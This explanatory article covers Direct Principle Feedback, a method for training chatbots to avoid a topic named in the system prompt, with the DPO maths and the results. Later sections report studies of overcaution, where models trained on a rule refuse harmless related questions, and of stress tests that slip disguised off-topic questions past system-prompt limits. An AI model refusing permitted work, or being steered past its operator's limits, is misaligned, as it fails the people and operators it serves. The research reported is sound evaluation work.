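# Direct Principle Feedback: training language models on revised answers instead of ranked ones

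## What is Direct Principle Feedback, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Direct Principle Feedback (DPF) is a method for training a language model to follow a written rule. A model criticises an answer that breaks the rule and rewrites it to comply. Training then makes the rewritten answer more likely relative to the original. Castricato, Lile and colleagues introduced the method in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (February 2024). They worked at SynthLabs, EleutherAI, Brown University and the chatbot company character.ai.

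Castricato and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities. It has no up-to-date information about universities elsewhere, so its operator instructs it not to bring up American ones and to respond with something about British ones instead. In the bad version, the chatbot calls Stanford an amazing school and asks which of its undergraduate programmes interest the student. In the good version, it declines to discuss American universities and offers help with British ones. The researchers wanted a single model that would obey this kind of instruction about any subject an operator chose.

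### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and it permanently changes the numbers inside the model. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation, like the instruction about American universities. It leaves those numbers unchanged and has an effect only while it is there. Researchers call this use of a prompt inference-time control, because inference means running a model after training has ended.

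Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce good answers. Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is only better than the other one, and that sometimes both are wrong.

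Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, uses such pairs indirectly. People compare answers, and a separate reward model learns from their comparisons to give any answer a single score. The main model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score well. A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score instead of text. Zhu, Frick and colleagues made *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* by replacing the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with one that outputs a number.

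In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF. Much of its appeal is the lower cost. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026 and one from a strong model at less than a cent. The model's judgements are also more consistent, but they carry its biases into the training data. Zhu and colleagues warn, for example, that their reward model probably shares GPT-4's bias towards long answers, because GPT-4 ranked the answers it was trained on.

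### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) coined the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. In constitutional AI (CAI), people write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and models do the labelling.

The process begins with an assistant that has been trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad answers, some written by people and the rest by a model imitating them. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers ask the assistant to critique its reply by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful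 content, and it advises the user against hacking the wifi.

A revised answer has the same form as an original one, so the cycle can repeat. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then discarded the harmful first answers and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

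In the ranking stage, the newly fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both as a multiple-choice question, together with a principle for choosing the less harmful one, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The original form of CAI therefore still relied on human judgement, though not about harm. Reinforcement learning against the preference model produced the final assistant.

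Crowdworkers who compared the models in open conversation judged the one trained only on revisions to be more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the revision-trained model also went through ranking and reinforcement learning, they judged it to be the less harmful of the two. The later stage therefore contributed a good deal, and a method that omits it has to get that improvement another way.

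### What DPF keeps and what it drops

By late 2023 open-source developers had begun to simplify CAI by leaving out critique and revision. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models that GPT-4 had scored. They paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three at random, then trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-4's rankings to train the chatbot Starling, released in November 2023, but they kept the reward model and optimised the chatbot against it. Both projects aimed mainly to make a better general assistant, and Tunstall and colleagues stated that they had not addressed safety.

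DPF instead keeps critique and revision and drops the comparison. Each revision in CAI produces two versions of an answer, and the supervised stage uses only the later one. DPF uses both, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the dispreferred one. No judge has to choose between them, because the order in which the model wrote them determines which is preferred.

| | Constitutional AI | Ranking-only RLAIF | DPF |
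|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the two answers | Two samples from the model after supervised training | Samples from one or more models | An answer and its revision |
| What picks the preferred answer | A model's choice under a written principle | A model's score or ranking | The revision always counts as better |
| Supervised training on revisions | Yes | No | No |
| Separate reward model | Yes | In Starling, not in Zephyr | No |
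| Final training step | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning or DPO | DPO or another preference method |

DPF also removes the supervised stage, although it still needs a starting model that can already follow instructions. Castricato and colleagues used an existing one.

Castricato and colleagues favor revision mainly because it gives more control over how the two answers differ. Two independently sampled answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy and other ways, and a judge's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. A revision should differ from the original mostly in what the principle addresses. It also follows from Lambert's point about preferred answers that if every sampled answer mentions the forbidden topic, the top-ranked one does too. However, DPF lacks the check that ranking provides. A revision can leave the fault in place or add a new one, and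 unless somebody filters the data, it is still used in training as the better answer. Castricato and colleagues also state that ranking-only pipelines cannot teach more complex principles, but they didn't train a model on ranked answers for comparison, so this claim rests only on how the methods are designed.

Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that a Hugging Face team was concurrently training on answers from before and after revision, as part of a replication of Constitutional AI (CAI). Castricato's team instead used the pairs to teach models to obey rules given only in the prompt.

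The body of the DPF paper makes clear that each training pair consists of a response and its revision. The critique helps the model write the revision, but DPO never trains on it, so a model trained with DPF does not learn to write critiques. The abstract's statement that DPF "uses DPO directly on critiques and revisions" can be misread to mean that the critique is half of the pair.

It is unclear how much the critique helps. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without one. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless, but with large models the difference almost vanished. The critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally better than the original answers. They kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. DPF might therefore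 work just as well without critiques if the revising model is strong enough.

### The Pink Elephant Problem

A developer who uses CAI chooses the principles before training, and everyone who later deploys the model gets the same ones. This works for a rule such as not helping with burglary, but poorly for the university adviser, because the next operator may want a chatbot that discusses only American universities. Training a separate model for each forbidden subject would work in principle, but each would need its own dataset, which Castricato and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive.

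The Pink Elephant Problem is the general task of getting a model to avoid one topic, the Pink Elephant, and discuss a related one, the Grey Elephant, when the prompt specifies both. For the adviser, American universities are the Pink Elephant and British universities are the Grey Elephant. The training aims to teach the general skill "don't talk about X", where X is specified only when someone uses the model.

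The name alludes to a familiar effect in people, in which trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more easily. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's experiments in the 1980s. One explanation is that people have to keep checking for the thought in order to avoid it, and the checking brings it back. A language model can fail in a similar way without any such checking. It computes the probability of each next word from all the text so far, and a prohibition adds the forbidden word to that text. The "do not" then has to outweigh the effect of that mention and of anything else in the conversation that makes the topic likely to come up. In Castricato and colleagues' tests, the smaller of their two models, before DPF training, brought up the Pink Elephant in 36% of conversations with the prohibition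 and 33% without it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured both forces in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a particular one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability *P*₀ that the model would give that word when nothing forbade it, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Where *P*₀ was below 0.2, 5% of the answers contained the forbidden word. Where it was 0.8 or higher, 44% did. The fitted curve is

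probability of violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve describes averages well and single prompts poorly: two prompts with the same *P*₀ often had very different violation rates.

Rana also looked at what the instruction did to the word's probability. In 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, the instruction had raised that probability, against 13% of the prompts where the model complied. Naming a word can therefore backfire. More often, though, the prohibition was simply too weak. In 40% of the failures it lowered the probability appreciably but not enough, and in the remaining third it changed little. Backfiring was typical only where the word had been an unlikely answer to begin with, and failures of that kind were rare. (These numbers come from a revised version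 of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors and reran every experiment.)

The university adviser could fail in both ways. If a student asks about Stanford, the natural reply is about an American university. In another conversation, the adviser might bring up American universities only because the system prompt mentioned them. The comparison is limited because Rana's model had to produce a single word and was given no Grey Elephant to use instead. Rana suggests that instructions might work better if they describe what to talk about or avoid naming the forbidden word, but did not test this.

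Mann and colleagues tested more models in less natural conditions. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, templated prompts that introduced a topic, forbade a word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of filler. They then measured the forbidden word's probability without having the models write a reply. In most of the models, the word was more probable soon after the prohibition than after the longest filler, a pattern they call ironic rebound. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound or even the reverse, which Mann and colleagues suspect is due to its training data or architecture. Using long filler as the baseline weakens the result somewhat, because a word may be more probable shortly after any mention of it, whether or not the prompt forbids it.

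All of these are small or older models. None has much more than 20 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Even in early 2024, a larger model followed a bare instruction more reliably. In Castricato and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 mentioned the Pink Elephant in 33% of conversations without the prohibition and 13% with it. Rana's 44% therefore does not reliably indicate how often a large model of late 2026 would fail.

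## How are the training pairs made, and what does DPO learn from them?

Castricato and colleagues needed many conversations in which a chatbot breaks an instruction to avoid some topic, each paired with a second version in which it obeys. Language models wrote nearly all of the text. The dataset has 162,000 multi-turn conversations across 29 subject areas. Producing it took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, and prototyping took roughly 20,000 to 30,000 more.

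### From topics to dialogues

The researchers first asked GPT-4 for 200 topics that people talk about in real life. They reviewed the list by hand, keeping everyday topics on which someone could responsibly deploy a chatbot and dropping oddities such as the legal system of extraterrestrial life. GPT-4 then listed things within each topic together with their main alternatives or competitors, producing about 2,500 pairs. The researchers checked by hand that the members of each pair were real alternatives and that a non-expert could tell them apart. The pairs included Nike and Adidas (from the topic of sports), Staples and Office Depot, absurdism and existentialism, and climate denial and climate science. The researchers wanted the members of each pair to be closely related so that a conversation about one could drift naturally to the other.

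An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, generated most of the remaining text. It produced two candidates each time, and the pipeline kept one based on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. DPF's data therefore involves some selection, but that selection doesn't affect which answer in a training pair counts as better.

StableBeluga2 generated 50 conversational themes that could lead from the Grey Elephant to the Pink one. The researchers then prompted it to write whole dialogues, but these weren't fluent or realistic enough, so they had it write a plan first. In one plan, the Pink Elephant is live orchestral performance, the Grey Elephant is synthesized music, and the theme is crossover concerts. The chatbot discusses musical taste, mentions live concerts, asks about the user's favourite, introduces crossover concerts and recommends a live orchestra. The model turned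 each plan into a dialogue with messages of one or two sentences, ending when the chatbot mentions the Pink Elephant. The researchers kept the dialogue and discarded the plan. The *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report* describes a later dataset in which models also follow a plan written before the conversation.

In an invented example, the topic is sports, Nike is the Pink Elephant, Adidas is the Grey Elephant, and the theme is a first half-marathon. The user says their Adidas trainers have served them well but feel heavy. The chatbot asks how far they run each week. The user says thirty kilometres and asks what to wear for the race. The chatbot replies, "For race day, many runners choose the Nike Vaporfly, which is very light."

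### Rewriting the last turn

StableBeluga2 next criticises the chatbot's last reply and rewrites it, removing the Pink Elephant and returning to the Grey one. The earlier turns stay the same. In the invented example, StableBeluga2 points out that the reply recommends a Nike shoe although the chatbot should avoid Nike. The revision reads: "For race day, many runners choose the Adidas Adizero, which is very light."

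The researchers found that they had to leave the plan out of the prompt for the revision step. When the plan was included, the model tended to leave the Pink Elephant in the revision, probably because the plan's last step was to mention it.

The researchers next removed faulty pairs. They cut each dialogue off at the chatbot's first mention of the Pink Elephant. (They describe this as part of cleaning, but it presumably came before the revision, which replaces that turn.) They then discarded a dialogue if the chatbot had mentioned the Pink Elephant before its last turn, if the original last turn did not mention it, or if the revised last turn did.

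To detect mentions, the researchers used two measures of spelling and one of meaning. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, and Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. To compare meaning, they used DistilBERT, a small, fast language model, to convert the last turn and the Pink Elephant into lists of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. They set the threshold at 0.8 because it visibly improved the data without discarding too much.

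The invented pair passes the filters because "Nike" appears in the original reply and nowhere else in the chatbot's turns. A revision that used only "Vaporfly" would be harder to catch, because it refers to Nike without using the name. The filters also don't check whether a revision mentions Adidas, or whether it is accurate or helpful. They replace only part of a judge's check in a ranking method, and they can do this with little effort because the principle is about whether a topic is named. There is no comparable test for a principle such as "be fair to both sides."

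Finally, the researchers split the data into training, validation and test sets (96%, 2% and 2%), with no elephant pair in more than one set. Two per cent of 2,500 pairs is about 50, so the test set covers far fewer topics than conversations. The same name could still appear in more than one set. For example, Nike could be paired with Adidas in training and with Puma in the test.

### The DPO loss

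Each training example now consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. The prompt contains the system prompt, which names both elephants, and the conversation up to the user's last message. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss for one such example as

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

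Here *x* is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (the revision) and y_l the dispreferred answer (the original). π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The logarithms are natural, σ is again the logistic function, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The margin is everything inside σ. It is positive when training has raised the revision's probability relative to the original's. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

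The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise a reward *r* minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

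Rafailov and colleagues combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Z(x) requires a lot of computation, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression in the loss. DPO therefore fits a reward model in the form of a ratio between two language models.

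This derivation fits DPF somewhat loosely. Bradley–Terry describes judges who sometimes disagree, whereas DPF always labels the revision as the preferred answer. With no conflicting labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. In practice, the loss flattens out as the margin grows, and training stops after a set number of steps.

### A worked example

Suppose that the two replies about running shoes have the following log-probabilities, which are also invented:

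| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (Adidas) | −42 | −41 | +1 |
| Original (Nike) | −30 | −36 | −6 |

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. With β = 0.5, the margin after training is 0.5 × (1 − (−6)) = 3.5. Since σ(3.5) is about 0.97, the loss falls to about 0.03.

The pair's effect on the model has also become small. Each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, is 1/2 for every pair at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. Here it has dropped to about 0.03.

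Yet the original reply is still more probable than the revision. It was e¹² (about 163,000) times as probable under the reference model, and it is e⁵ (about 148) times as probable after training. The chatbot won't necessarily recommend Nike 148 times as often, since it could name either brand in many other sentences. But the example shows that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will avoid the forbidden answer. The loss measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two replies, and if the reference model strongly favored the forbidden one, the shift may be too small to reverse them.

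Most of the improvement in the example comes from making the original answer less likely. The revision's probability could even have fallen, which is called likelihood displacement. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that this happens particularly when the two answers differ in only a few tokens.

The replies also share their first seven words, "For race day, many runners choose the". An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The terms for the shared words are identical in both replies, so they cancel in the margin. Suppose the shared words contribute −9 to each reply's log-probability under the reference model and −8 after training. Without them, the revision's log-probability is −33 both before and after training, and the original's falls from −21 to −28. The margin is still 0.5 × (0 + 7) = 3.5.

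The signal therefore comes from the point where the replies first differ, at "Adidas" and "Nike", and from everything after it. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the later words need not cancel even when they are identical. "Which is very light" follows Adidas in one reply and Nike in the other, so its probability can differ, and DPO adjusts it too. So even when a pair differs in a single respect, DPO doesn't separate the words that matter from the rest. In the paper's data records, only 13% to 20% of the tokens, on average, determined whether the output was correct, and much of standard DPO's update could go to the other tokens.

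### Two separate ideas

DPF, as Castricato and colleagues used it, combines two ideas that can work independently. The first is to treat the revised answer as better than the original, without having a judge compare them. This would work equally well for a fixed rule such as "never mention Nike", and the Hugging Face team replicating CAI used revision pairs this way.

The second idea is to put the forbidden topic in the prompt and vary it between examples. If every example forbade Nike, the model could reduce the loss by making Nike unlikely everywhere, without using the instruction. When one example forbids Nike and another forbids Office Depot, the instruction identifies which name to avoid each time, including for pairs the model has never seen. A developer could make such data without revision by sampling several answers to each prompt and sorting them by whether they contain the forbidden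 name.

Varying the topic lets the model learn to obey the instruction but does not force it to. Every dialogue leads from the Grey Elephant towards the Pink Elephant, and the preferred answer always avoids the Pink one. A model could do well by learning never to mention a competitor, whatever the system prompt says. Examples where the prompt allows the change of subject and the preferred answer makes it would discourage this shortcut, but the dataset contains only examples of avoidance. Castricato and colleagues also tested the trained model without the prohibition, which can show whether it learned the shortcut.

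### Training choices

Castricato and colleagues trained OpenHermes 7B and 13B, two open chat models built on Meta's Llama 2. The Llama 2 licence limited their choice of models, because StableBeluga2 is also derived from Llama 2 and they could not use its output to train models outside that family.

Castricato and colleagues left out supervised fine-tuning because the dataset includes conversations in which the user mentions the Pink Elephant and the chatbot has to steer away, which they considered unsuitable for a model to imitate. This brief explanation is not entirely convincing, because supervised training can be restricted to the revised last turn. The Hugging Face team used its revision pairs for both supervised training and DPO. Castricato and colleagues did not train a version with a supervised stage, so it is unclear whether leaving it out helped.

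They set β to 0.5, which they describe as relatively large, because they wanted a model that behaved like the original except when its system prompt named a topic to avoid. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference. The worked example shows why, since a combined change of 7 in the two log-probabilities produces a margin of 3.5 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, which Rafailov and colleagues also tried, the same margin requires a change of 35. β also multiplies the size of each update, so a larger value makes the updates larger at first, but they shrink sooner.

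The final models were trained for one pass through the data, or about 2,400 updates of 64 conversations each. The researchers had tried three passes with the 7B model but found that the second and third added little. A single pass was also less likely to disturb the model's other abilities.

The design also means that OpenHermes wrote neither answer in any pair. In the standard DPO procedure, both answers come from the reference model. When they come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch. DPF skipped this step, so some of the training may have gone into suppressing sentences that OpenHermes would rarely have produced, and less into suppressing its own ways of mentioning the Pink Elephant.

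It is uncertain how much this matters. Lambert reports that many researchers suspect that using answers from other models limits what DPO can achieve, and that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, made sure to include some of the model's own answers. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later took preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Their approach follows the Delta Learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference between the answers matters more than which models produced them. If the hypothesis is right, it favours DPF, because the answers in each pair come from the same model and so are less likely to differ in general quality or style.

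Castricato and colleagues describe the choice of DPO as arbitrary and say another objective could replace it. Lambert likewise considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Some alternatives would address DPF's weaknesses. Conservative DPO, for example, assumes that a certain fraction of the preference labels are wrong, which is reasonable when some revisions fail. But the same pair can also score differently under another objective. SimPO has no reference model and instead compares the average log-probability per token. If the two replies about running shoes had the same number of tokens, the pair would still be in the wrong order under SimPO after training, because the Nike reply remains more probable.

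The researchers report trying only one alternative to DPO, which was ILQL, a reinforcement learning method that works from a fixed dataset. They could not find settings that kept the model from mentioning the Pink Elephant without making its text incoherent, so all of their DPF results come from DPO.

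## Did the trained models avoid topics named in the prompt?

DPF training roughly halved how often the OpenHermes models mentioned a forbidden topic, but they still mentioned it in about one conversation in six. These models were built from Llama 2, and the result dates from early 2024.

### The test

Castricato and colleagues tested the models on the 2% of conversations they had held out. They removed the chatbot's last reply and had each model write a new one, with and without a system prompt telling it not to mention the Pink Elephant. In some conversations the user asks about the Pink Elephant directly, while in others it would be odd to bring it up. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the Pink Elephant, directly or indirectly.

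To check GPT-4's grading, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies, 50 from each of four models. They didn't know which model had written a reply or how GPT-4 had graded it. GPT-4 agreed with one of them on 98.5% of the replies and with the other on 94.5%, and the two agreed with each other on 95.5%. So GPT-4 was about as reliable as a person at this narrow task.

| Model | Mentions without the prohibition | Mentions with it | Reduction (percentage points) |
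|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% | −3 |
| OpenHermes-7B with DPF | 34% | 17% | 17 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| OpenHermes-13B with DPF | 34% | 15% | 19 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | 20 |

In the text, Castricato and colleagues define the "With Prompt" figure as the share of successes, but the caption of their results table makes clear that it is the share of mentions. Their validation results are consistent with the caption. In validation, the 7B model avoided the topic 65.6% of the time before training and 80.2% after one pass through the data, which is close to what the table implies. Second and third passes raised this only to 81.2% and 82.8%.

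Some of the recorded failures may be polite refusals that name the Pink Elephant. The researchers' own example of good behaviour does this, with the chatbot apologising that it cannot answer questions about American universities. A reply can also pass the grading question even if it is useless or ignores the Grey Elephant, as long as it avoids the forbidden topic. The researchers read some of the replies and found them coherent, with mostly graceful changes of subject, but they published no figures on this.

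### What the numbers support

The trained models still mentioned the Pink Elephant in 34% of conversations when nothing forbade it, so they had not simply stopped mentioning competitors altogether. But every prohibition in the test named the topic the conversation was heading towards, so a model could do well by avoiding all competitors whenever the system prompt contained a prohibition, regardless of the name in it. A researcher could check this by forbidding Office Depot in a conversation about running shoes and seeing whether the model mentioned Nike less often.

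The overall failure rate includes the roughly two thirds of conversations in which the topic would not have come up anyway. If the failures fell mostly in the remaining third, the trained models named the topic in 44% to 50% of those conversations, and GPT-4 did so in about 40%. Castricato and colleagues did not report separate results for conversations in which the user asked about the topic directly.

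The paper's claim that the 13B model performs as well as GPT-4 is fair for this test. The rates of 15% and 13% each have a stated error of about one percentage point, and the real uncertainty may be larger because the conversations cover only about 50 elephant pairs. This uncertainty also weakens the paper's claim that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it. The evidence is a three-point rise in the 7B model, while the 13B model did not change and the other two models mentioned the topic less.

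The trained models were tested on new topics in conversations similar to those used in training. StableBeluga2 wrote both sets of dialogues in the same way, and the system prompt had the same form. No real users took part, and each model wrote only one reply per conversation. Castricato and colleagues left to future work whether a model could avoid a whole category or several topics at once. The lack of a test on categories is a notable gap, since "American universities" is itself a category.

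Training seems to have done little harm to the models' other abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality scored out of 10, the 7B model's score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model's fell from 6.28 to 6.09. Their averages on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly, from 57.40 to 58.12 for the 7B model and from 61.36 to 61.75 for the 13B model.

The researchers also tried classifier-free guidance, which needs no training. It compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With a guidance strength of 1.5, no model's mention rate changed by more than one point. The prohibition had almost no effect on the original OpenHermes models, so guidance had little to exaggerate. The baselines in the table were prompted but not trained for the Pink Elephant Problem, so the experiment shows that training on this data helped, but not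 that DPF was the best way to use it.

### Rules applied too widely

A chatbot that avoids a forbidden topic may also refuse harmless questions about related topics. DPF's data could encourage this, since every example rewards avoidance. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied the problem at about the same time, using rules that apply only in some situations, such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss. They wanted to train each rule into the model so that nobody had to repeat it in the prompt.

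For each of 100 rules, GPT-4 wrote prompts to which the rule applied and similar-looking prompts to which it did not. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered the first kind, then revised its answers to follow the rule. Stephan and colleagues trained the model on these pairs of original and revised answers with DPO. In their own method, C3PO, they also trained it to reproduce its original answers where the rule did not apply. They scored how much better each trained model followed the rule than the original model did (from −1 to 1), and how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same (lower is better).

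| Method | Following the rule where it applies | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Plain DPO is the closest of these to DPF, and it did worst on both measures. The comparison is imperfect because DPF's rule is in the prompt, and without that rule the DPF models behaved as before. But putting a rule in the prompt also caused a good deal of unwanted change, even though the prompt told the model to apply the rule only where relevant. Castricato and colleagues did not test for this kind of error.

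*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from models trained at Tencent to obey prohibitions that vary between prompts. About a quarter of the 2,500 training examples were legitimate questions that the prohibition didn't affect. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that preserved good answers to those questions, the share of legitimate test questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered fell from 93% to 62%. Its compliance with prohibitions hardly changed (72.3% against 73.0%). A test that measures only avoidance, as DPF's did, would have missed the drop in legitimate questions answered.

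Li and colleagues also argue that DPO is poorly suited to prohibitions, because it penalises a whole answer when only a few words break the rule. In their method, the model being trained writes an answer, and two identical copies of a teacher model predict each word of it, but only one copy sees the prohibition. Training concentrates on the places where their predictions differ most, because the prohibition matters there. This method beat the others they tried, but they did not compare it with plain DPO, so they support their argument against DPO only with reasoning and indirect comparisons.

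### How well newer models keep to topic limits

Some newer models follow a simple instruction not to mention something far better than OpenHermes did. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using the five forbidden words on its card. Gemma-3-4B, smaller than either OpenHermes model, produced valid descriptions for 34.0% of the 194 cards when the prompt left out the forbidden words and 91.2% when it listed them. gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off. Taboo is easier in some ways, since the model gives one short description, with no conversation that could lead it to break the rule.

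If the rule only forbids certain words, software can also block them as the model writes. This raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5%. But *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that forbidden concepts still shaped what models wrote even when the models avoided the words.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested a different kind of limit. They gave each model 21 roles, such as a bank's assistant, with system prompts that set out what it could discuss. They then asked it on-topic questions, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. These are some of the results in English:

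| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of autumn 2025 could therefore keep to a subject quite reliably, and those of late 2026 are stronger in general. But an exam question put to a bank's assistant is easier to recognise as off-topic than a rival brand in a conversation about shoes. Reasoning helped less consistently here than in Taboo, where a model only has to check its answer against a list. In five of the seven sizes of Qwen-3 tested both ways, turning reasoning on reduced refusals of plain off-topic questions. In the 32-billion-parameter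 version, refusals fell from 96.5% to 37.9%. Lei and colleagues suspect that these models reason their way into accepting a question.

One failure can also lead to others. Lei and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B play a human-resources assistant. It refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. DPF's experiment could not reveal this weakness because the researchers had discarded every dialogue in which the chatbot mentioned the Pink Elephant before its last turn.

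The closest recent equivalent to the Pink Elephant Problem is one part of a test by Li and colleagues. The test covers competitors and out-of-scope topics, along with copyrighted material and output formats. Its questions are designed to provoke violations, and some avoid obvious keywords. Qwen3-8B complied with 25.0% of these prohibitions before training and 60.0% after it, so the problem remains unsolved, at least for small models. A fixed reminder to obey, placed at the start of the model's reasoning, raised compliance to 49.3% without training, but reduced the share of legitimate questions the model answered from 86% to 46%.

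Language models still make mistakes with even simple negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

### From one kind of rule to many

Avoiding a named topic is one case of following whatever principles the prompt contains. One approach is to have the model critique and revise its answers when it is used. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a list of principles in the prompt and had the model answer, then rate its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating was below 3, the model criticised and rewrote the answer. On twelve deliberately unusual principles, this reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of violations from 7.7% to 3.5%, and Claude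 3.5 Haiku's from 47.3% to 13.3%. It also used about five times as many tokens with GPT-4.1-mini.

The procedure produces original and revised answers like those in DPF, and Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on them. Without the principles in its prompt, the model scored an average of 1.68 out of 5 for following them before training, 1.70 after DPO on the pairs and 4.60 after supervised training on the revisions alone. The supervised run used a learning-rate multiplier 20 times as high as the DPO run, so the difference may not be due to the method.

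In November 2026, much the same team published *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to train a model to check and revise its own drafts. The paper does not cite the DPF paper, but its method also varies the principles during training so that the model has to read them. Each training prompt comes with principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. Supervised training first teaches the model to write a draft, assess it against the principles and, if necessary, critique and revise it. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the examples for this stage.

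The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. A judge model compares each draft with the untrained model's answer and each revision with its draft, then ranks the whole group. This brings back the comparison of answers that DPF had removed. For Tulu-3-8B, one of the five models trained, the second stage raised the win rate against the original model with a system prompt from 78.2% to 94.7%. When the untrained Tulu was the judge in the second stage, the win rate was still 89.2%.

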